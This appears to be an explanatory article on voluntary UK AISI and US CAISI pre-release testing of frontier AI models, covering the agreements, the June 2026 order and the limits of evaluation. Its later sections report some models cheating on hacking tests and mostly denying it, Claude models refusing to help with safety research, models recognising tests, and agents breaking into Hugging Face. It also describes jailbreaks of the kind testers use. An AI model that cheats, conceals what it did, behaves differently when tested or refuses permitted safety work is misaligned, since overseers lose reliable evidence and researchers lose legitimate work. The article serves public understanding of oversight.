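# Government testing of AI models before release: access without a veto

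## What are government pre-deployment testing agreements?

A government pre-deployment testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement in which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) lets a state body examine a new model before its public release. Government staff test what the model can do, chiefly in fields such as hacking and biological weapons, and report their findings to the developer. The developer alone decides whether and when to release the model. The testers can advise against a release, but they have no legal power to stop it.

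Two bodies test the strongest models in this way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but it signed its current agreements as CAISI.

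In Britain, at least, the lack of a veto was deliberate. When ministers set up the institute, they told Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it was not a regulator and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its tests have no pass mark and are not meant to designate any system as safe because, as ministers conceded, a test may miss the limits of what a model can do. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the institute tested its model, but not that the government cleared it.

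Ministers still gave several reasons for testing. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, with no common standard, and no outsider could verify the results. National security tests also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

### Money, staff and reach

The Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the American institute, CAISI, "tiny" and put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director.

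UK AISI started with more money. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had an initial £100 million, and in 2023 the government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) but did not say how many years it would cover.

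The institute's place in Whitehall is less clear than its funding. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on a website that still lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the institute's parent department. That may be out of date. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Prime Minister reorganised departments in July 2026, and there is now a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

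The British institute has many times the budget of its US counterpart, but it has no legal power over the companies that develop most of the strongest models. Those companies have their headquarters in the United States and China, and in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described them as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. The institute therefore depends heavily on their goodwill.

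### From Bletchley Park to the agreements of May 2026

The British government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, and later that year the Prime Minister reported that leading AI companies had pledged to give it priority access to their systems. On 2 November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that governments have a growing role in making sure that someone other than the developer does it.

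The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official record, states that participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing and "expressed the shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company undertook to hand over a particular model, to do so by a particular date, or to wait for the result before launching. Governments gained a role in finding out whether a model was dangerous, but the companies still decided what to do next. Press coverage made the arrangement sound firmer. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, described a "landmark new agreement" under which officials would examine the companies' models, and the UK government told reporters that companies would no longer be solely responsible for determining whether frontier models are safe.

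The United States set up its own institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The first formal American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed on 29 August 2024, and NIST announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to cooperate. Both provided for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

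The Trump administration changed the institute's name and emphasis but kept the testing, although it was sceptical of AI safety as a cause and many observers had expected it to turn the institute towards speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson told the news site Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, which brought the total to five developers. Meta, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI and Mistral AI, which had all been at Bletchley Park, appeared in neither the 2024 announcement nor the 2026 one.

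NIST also reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that the developers had not yet released. NIST gave this total directly after a sentence that covered testing before release, assessment after release and other research. It did not break the total down, so it is unclear from the figure how many models CAISI examined in time for a finding to affect a launch.

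CAISI's remit has narrowed. In 2024 the American institute was to study safety risks in general. According to NIST's current description, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has tasks that have little to do with testing American models for danger: assessing the systems of foreign adversaries, tracking international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The British plan of 2023 was broader, covering harms to society, such as manipulation and bias, and the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system.

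Neither government has made the testing compulsory. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. On 30 November, three years after the Bletchley Park summit, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, as his office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

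### What the testers look at

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley Park defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that people dispute the term. In practice, it covers the leading models of a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

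A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do. To test hacking ability, for example, the testers give the model a piece of software with a known flaw and the tools a human attacker would have, then record whether it finds the flaw and how far it gets in exploiting it. They can compare the result with that of an earlier model or a human specialist. The evaluation measures ability, but somebody still has to judge how much ability is too much. The Commons committee counted the lack of any agreed threshold of acceptable risk among the gaps in the British system.

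Developers use safeguards to prevent harmful use of their models. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Safeguards complicate a capability evaluation, because a model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could write one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. If one of these versions performs poorly, that is better evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill than refusals from the version released to the public.

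Testers can also leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. A method of doing this is called a jailbreak, for example a wording that gets the model to answer a question it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker and far more alarming to a developer. The two kinds of test belong together because weak safeguards matter much more when the model has dangerous capabilities.

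When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. The developer's own account is often the main one outside readers have of what happened before release.

### Access, advice, publication and veto

A government can test a model without approving it and without the developer following its recommendations. News reports that a government "tested" a model can suggest otherwise, and they conflate four things that a testing body may or may not have.

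The agreements chiefly give testers access to a model. The terms the developer has accepted determine how much access testers get, in what form and for how long. No British statute secures this access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will see new models before release.

Testers may give advice to the developer, who can then repair a weakness before launch, or to a minister. UK AISI advised the Prime Minister in a letter of 29 November 2026. Its directors wrote that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain they were. The Prime Minister read that passage aloud to a Commons committee the next day. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business and science committee, published the exchange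 as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Prime Minister cited the institute's views among his reasons for seeking international limits on AI. He clearly took the letter seriously, but it placed no duty on any company.

Publication means the public learns the findings. A testing body can have access and publish nothing, and CAISI had stopped releasing its reports by August 2026. A testing body can also publish findings about a model without special access to it. For example, CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 without an agreement because the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

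Neither institute has a veto, meaning a legal power to prevent or postpone a release. When the US government restricted models in June 2026, it used other means, outside the testing agreements. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car testing, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. Car makers must follow those standards, but under the agreements, an AI developer that receives a worrying report from either institute has no such rules to follow.

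Three questions remain about how the system works in practice. The first is what happens after a bad result, since only the company, which has a product to sell, can act on it. The second is whether any developer has delayed a launch because of what a government tester found. The third is who answers to whom. UK AISI needs the cooperation of the companies it examines. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

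## What do the agreements oblige each side to do?

The published agreements impose no legal obligations on either side. The British government has put three memoranda with developers on its website, all expressly non-binding. NIST announced CAISI's agreements in press releases that summarise the terms but do not include the text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate scheme for models with strong hacking abilities, and the White House has refused to publish the scheme's rules. The public documents do not specify how many days a tester has with a model or who decides what the public is told, which are the terms a tester would most want to know.

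### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made the three agreements on the government's behalf. They are short and mostly about economic growth. The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which the Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed that February. It covers AI in public services, supply chains, start-ups and data on how people use AI. In the one clause about the institute, the two sides agree to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together on reducing those risks. Anthropic does not promise access to any model, released or unreleased.

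DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser. The parties "will collaborate" to understand and mitigate security risks, but the specific activities all follow the words "may include": a larger partnership with UK AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, and work on safeguards. The word "evaluating" appears once, in the section on infrastructure. OpenAI described the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

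Google DeepMind went furthest. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for joint research on safety and security, and to share more technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The parties did not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, access before other outside researchers, or a higher usage limit. Google DeepMind could hand over a model on the morning of its launch and still comply with the text.

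This memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, into late 2028. The other two have no end date. None of the three contains a procedure for leaving, but they are not binding, so a party can stop cooperating at any time without breaking a contract.

DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind is more precise on other subjects. Taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for government work, and neither side may process personal data without a separate data-sharing agreement. The memorandum has no equivalent clause on the confidentiality of an unreleased model or on who may publish a finding about it.

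Those terms may exist elsewhere. Each memorandum leaves any binding agreements between the parties untouched, and a company lending an unreleased model would normally want a confidentiality contract first. The testing doesn't depend on the memoranda. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023, two years before the memorandum, to test its most capable models. They presented the memorandum as a way to broaden the partnership from testing into research, with shared data and joint publications, but did not describe the terms of the earlier testing.

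Members of Parliament have also asked about early access, without getting an answer. In a written question in January 2026, an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The junior minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could use, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but said it aims to publish results where possible. Under that policy, the public learns that UK AISI has had access to a model only if the institute or the developer discloses it.

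### The American agreements

CAISI appears to get more from developers than the British memoranda promise, though the evidence is NIST's own summaries. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to models and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The government has since renegotiated both to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not explain in its announcement which terms had changed, and neither did the spokesperson quoted by Axios.

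According to NIST, the agreements of May 2026 also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Classified testing lets specialists use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that they could not take to a company's office. It also makes publication less likely, since a report based on secret material may be secret too.

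Much of NIST's summary describes what happens in practice without specifying what the agreements require. For example, NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions without full safeguards, but this does not mean that they have to. NIST also describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and "voluntary" presumably means that a developer may read CAISI's findings and change nothing. The agreements are probably non-binding, as memoranda of understanding usually are, but the summaries do not make this clear.

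| Term | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | UK–Google DeepMind | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text published by the government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, summaries only |
| Access to models | None promised | None promised | "Priority technical access" | Before and after release |
| Versions without safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Developers often supply them |
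| Minimum time for testing | None | None | None | None in the summaries |
| Developer's staff time for testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not in the summaries |
| Confidentiality | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Personal data only | Not in the summaries, but classified testing is possible |
| Right to publish findings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not in the summaries |
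| Duration | Open-ended | Open-ended | 36 months | Not in the summaries |
| Leaving early | No clause, non-binding | No clause, non-binding | No clause, non-binding | Not in the summaries |

If UK AISI receives a model two days before launch, it can't cite any clause in the published texts to object. The lack of published terms on timing can also hurt a developer, which has no deadline to cite if testing takes too long.

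### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The President's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second American route for examining models before release, alongside CAISI's. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office in late May to watch the President sign an almost identical draft. It cancelled the event after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

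Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Both the draft and the final order exclude that. The maximum length of the government's early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30 between May and June.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's clause-by-clause account, Section 3(a) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests to measure and compare models' hacking ability. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the final decision on each one.

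CAISI has at most a minor part in this. The agencies must consult its parent, NIST, when they design the tests, according to Lennett, but NIST is not on the list of bodies the NSA consults before it designates a particular model. Ropes & Gray considered it significant that the power to designate models had gone to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them, and the public has no chance to comment on what they should be. The firm also expects some foreign developers to hesitate before they submit a model to American intelligence.

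Section 3(b) told the same officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank or a power company repair its systems, provided the company gets the model before criminals do. Part of the scheme's purpose is therefore to give defenders access first, which is separate from deciding whether anyone should have the model.

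The order is more explicit than the British memoranda about protecting the developer, making government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Ropes & Gray noted that the details were still open to negotiation and advised companies to examine them before opting in.

Section 3(c) contains the promise the industry cared about, which is that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models.

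### Thirty days before what?

The order does not require a developer to wait a month before launching a model, though many accounts give that impression.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's 30 days would run from 1 September to 1 October, ending two months before the public launch. The published terms would not prevent the developer from then bringing the public launch forward to 2 October.

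Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that hands the model over on 28 September has still given access "for up to 30 days". The order attaches no consequence to the end of the window. If the testers have not finished by 1 October, or have found something alarming, the developer can still go ahead with its partners as planned. A real waiting period would need a minimum length and a ban on release until it ended. The 90 days in the May draft would not have been a real waiting period either, because officials had counted them in the same way.

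Press summaries tend to leave this out. The one attached to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order that asks companies to share previews of new models "before they are released to the public". That is accurate but incomplete, and readers will naturally assume that the preview period is counted back from the public launch. Even Ropes & Gray, whose account is otherwise careful, wrote of a "government-managed pre-release review window" and at one point called the access a "requirement", though it stresses elsewhere in the same alert that the whole scheme is voluntary.

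### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework. A few days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unclear: the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was really voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) then reported a White House official's announcement that the work was complete and that talks on next steps had begun. But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), so the earlier questions remained open for outsiders.

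*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the large developers had read the framework, while most open-source developers had not seen it in advance. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for its publication. On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House had still not released it.

This secrecy extends beyond the test to the procedure around it. Officials have good reason to hide benchmark questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not obviously justify hiding procedural details such as how a company applies, how long officials have to answer, or what a company may do if it disagrees.

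The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with some exemptions. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (a White House office), the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products, without legislation or outside oversight.

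The first response came quickly, but officials had redacted its 132 pages nearly in full, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Marcus learned from the pages that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents that identify trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. This appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order set up to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group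 that month. In a letter of 30 October, officials told Protect Democracy that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

They did have to list what they were withholding, and the list is the most informative public document about the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026;
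- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, which the government gave as the record covering the scheme's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government gave several grounds for withholding these records, including national security, legal advice, and confidential business information. It said disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

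When asked for the legal basis of the scheme, which was already operating, the government pointed to a draft of the order written nine days before the President signed the final version. The draft reportedly includes a discussion of legal authorities between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The list contains no separate legal opinion and nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

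### Can a voluntary scheme be compulsory in practice?

The law firm Ropes & Gray argued in June that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become what courts call a standard of care, the level of caution that a reasonable company would show. A developer that stayed out could then face informal pressure, damage to its reputation and, by implication, a harder time in court if its model did harm. The firm compared the order to California's certification scheme for AI suppliers to the state, which formally covers only those suppliers but may shape what other customers expect.

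So far the evidence for this mechanism is thin. A standard of care has to be something others can know about, but the government is fighting to keep the seven-page framework secret. A court would struggle to fault a company for ignoring rules it had never been allowed to read. The list of participants is also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the industry takes part. The argument is stronger for CAISI's agreements. Five leading developers have signed them publicly, and a sixth that refused would face pressure to explain why, although signing commits a company to little that outsiders can check.

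In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed another White House pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the pledge as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The White House would have had less need for a new pledge that is only morally binding if the August framework had already become compulsory in practice.

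The government can also make a voluntary scheme compulsory more crudely, by penalizing developers that refuse, and there is better evidence for this. The federal government is a large customer, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts. Allen cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a case of retaliation against a developer that had set limits on the use of its technology. In June 2026 the government also restricted models through export-control law, so every developer knows that officials have other tools if a request fails.

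Section 3(c) gives a developer little protection against this kind of pressure. It prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws or its freedom to buy from someone else.

The 28 messages are the best evidence that part of the scheme already works like a permit. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Apparently, developers sent the White House lists of customers and officials replied with the names they had cleared. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing customers five weeks before the framework was complete. Under the June order, developers and the government were to choose partners together, but clearance suggests that the government has the final say.

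Still, the list does not show whether officials ever refused a name, or whether any developer went ahead without an answer. It also concerns early access by selected customers and does not cover permission to launch to the public. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes Protect Democracy's claim in court that a "secret de facto regulatory regime" now governs frontier models. That claim looks plausible for the choice of trusted partners, but the framework documents do not establish it for public release.

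Critics of the order disagreed about how voluntary it was from the day the President signed it. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who dismissed the order as "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who saw a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" that would give officials more ways to control AI. They could both be right, because no published rule requires developers to cooperate or limits how officials can pressure them. A proper test would be to find a developer that stayed out of the framework and see whether it then released its model without trouble, but nobody outside can identify one while the government keeps the participants secret. Some members of Congress would put the government's role into statute, which would at least make the duties on both sides public.

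## What can a test before release show?

A test before release can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can seldom show that the model is unable to. A reassuring result depends on which version the testers had, how long they had it, how hard they tried to elicit dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, whether the model identified the situation as a likely test.

### One test from start to finish

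UK AISI had tested its first unreleased model by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). That October, it described its testing procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Parts of the procedure were still goals, and the institute has tightened its security since, but the document is a useful guide to the order of steps in a test.

Because a launch may be close, staff write the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the results report before the model arrives. The institute's research directors and outside advisers comment on them. The company and the exercise get separate code names, and only staff on a named list know what is coming.

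The developer then gives testers access to the model. UK AISI said good testing needs both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Testers also want to switch the filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a particular kind of task. They want regular talks with the developer's own evaluators, partly to check their results against the company's. The published British memoranda contain no promise of any of this.

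The length of testing depends on the results. A light round consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If it reveals a relevant jump in ability, a standard round adds another week or two of hand-tailored prompting, new attack strategies and some probing by specialists. A large jump or a worrying finding leads to several more weeks of expert work. Testing an alarming model could therefore take well over a month, so a fixed launch date is most likely to cut testing short for the models that most need a long test. Another weakness, which the institute acknowledged, is that nothing triggers the deeper rounds if the light round misses a danger.

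To measure capability in chemistry or biology, testers ask the model large sets of questions, and a second AI model marks the answers against rubrics that specialists wrote. For hacking, they rely heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which they hide a piece of data in a target computer system and see whether the model can retrieve it. Specialists also question the model by hand, either working through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or giving it an open goal like "make a lot of money". The slowest method is a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Testers may also give partial credit, to see whether a model that fails is getting close to succeeding.

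A low score can reflect a weak model or a weak effort by the testers. Better prompts, extra training and better software tools can all raise the score. In 2026 UK AISI reported that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured capability, and even how fast AI as a whole seems to be progressing.

Specialists test safeguards separately, by looking for jailbreaks. In the institute's first published tests, in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks worked on the publicly available models it examined. By December 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested in some way, and a few hours is not long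 for a determined criminal group. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the times people needed by hand may overstate the protection.

The developer is meant to get the findings before launch, but not the full method. The institute also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests.

The public sees less of what these tests find. By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, before or after release. On its blog, it had published pre-deployment reports on two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a study of whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would misbehave. It presented its wider results as trends across many models. In 2026, it published separate reports on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and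 GPT-5.5.

### The tested version and the released version

Some differences between the tested model and the released one are deliberate, as when testers use a helpful-only version that no customer will use. Others result from the release schedule. To gain time, UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions similar to the final one, but it said that how to define "similar" was an open scientific problem.

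One version of a model can be a good proxy for another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The snapshot was unavailable for one comparison, so they used the released model, which had given very similar results on related measures. This evidence covers only one model and a few measures of whether it could recognise a test, so it doesn't show that a late change to a model would leave its hacking ability or safeguards unchanged.

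The model also changes after launch. Developers add web search, allow longer inputs or let customers fine-tune it, and outsiders write better software for running it as an agent. The institute listed all of these as reasons to test again.

A test timed to the public launch can also come too late, because it misses whatever a model does inside the company before then. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some incidents arise too early in development for tests of the final version to catch. Its example is the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do that work itself, so it has an interest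 in the conclusion. But UK AISI, which has no such commercial interest, also wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development.

### What twenty failures rule out

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do something. Failures prove much less, and simple arithmetic gives the limit.

Suppose testers set a model the same hacking task 20 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. At 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out success rates above roughly 14%, but not a rate of 10% or 5%.

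If each attempt to attack a model has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts in a row will all fail about 36% of the time, so a test with no successes would not be surprising. But someone who tried 100 times would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once, and an attacker usually needs only one success.

More attempts help, but slowly:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
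|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Testers can repeat short, machine-marked questions thousands of times, but not the expert work they learn most from. UK AISI said it usually tried each scenario in that work only once, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

These figures also overstate what the test can show, because they assume that the attempts resemble what a real attacker would do. If every attempt used the same mediocre prompt, 3,000 failures would be little evidence that a better prompt would fail, and repeating the same prompt more times wouldn't help. In 2024 UK AISI admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that its methods came close to the most a well-motivated person could get out of a model.

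Testers also need to check a model's successes. A model that gets the flag by a forbidden shortcut has not shown the skill that the task was meant to measure, so a tester who counts it as a success could overstate the danger. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on cheating in its hacking tests. All five models it examined had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI treated its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection method could miss cases.

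### What a model can do and what it will do

Of the subjects the institutes test most, hacking is the easiest to test, because a model either retrieves the flag (a hidden piece of text) or doesn't. Biology is harder because nobody can safely test whether a model can help make a pathogen by letting it do so. Testers use harmless tasks instead, and then have to show that these are good substitutes for the dangerous ones. In both fields, testers are trying to find out what the model can do when it tries.

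UK AISI (2026) describes a model as aligned if it reliably acts as people intend, including respecting the limits they have given it. Alignment tests try to show what a model will do when nobody is pushing it towards a particular action. They have no clear marker of success like the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise.

Souly and colleagues, for example, tested the Opus 4.5 snapshot, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. They put each model in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, asked it to help with work such as writing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and watched for sabotage. They varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the research targeted the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, also played the user and supplied the results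 of the assistant's actions.

The team found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. The Opus snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 did often refuse to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning.

Souly and colleagues called this only "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage because they saw several limits to their tests. A model with such a tendency might act on it only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or might wait for some other trigger. The researchers tested one kind of misconduct in a limited set of scenarios. For GPT-5, they also lacked access to the full chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

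Null results are weaker evidence about how a model will behave than about whether it can hack. A model that fails a hacking task 300 times was at least attempting the task, whereas 300 tests without misbehavior may mean either that the model is well behaved or that the tests didn't include the situation in which it would act differently.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model can tell when it is being evaluated, its good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

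To make their tests realistic, Souly and colleagues copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They then asked the models to distinguish these simulations from real records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. On ordinary tasks the best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did better on the sabotage scenarios because the task itself was suspicious, since few real users ask an assistant to help make its successor more obedient. The Opus snapshot raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

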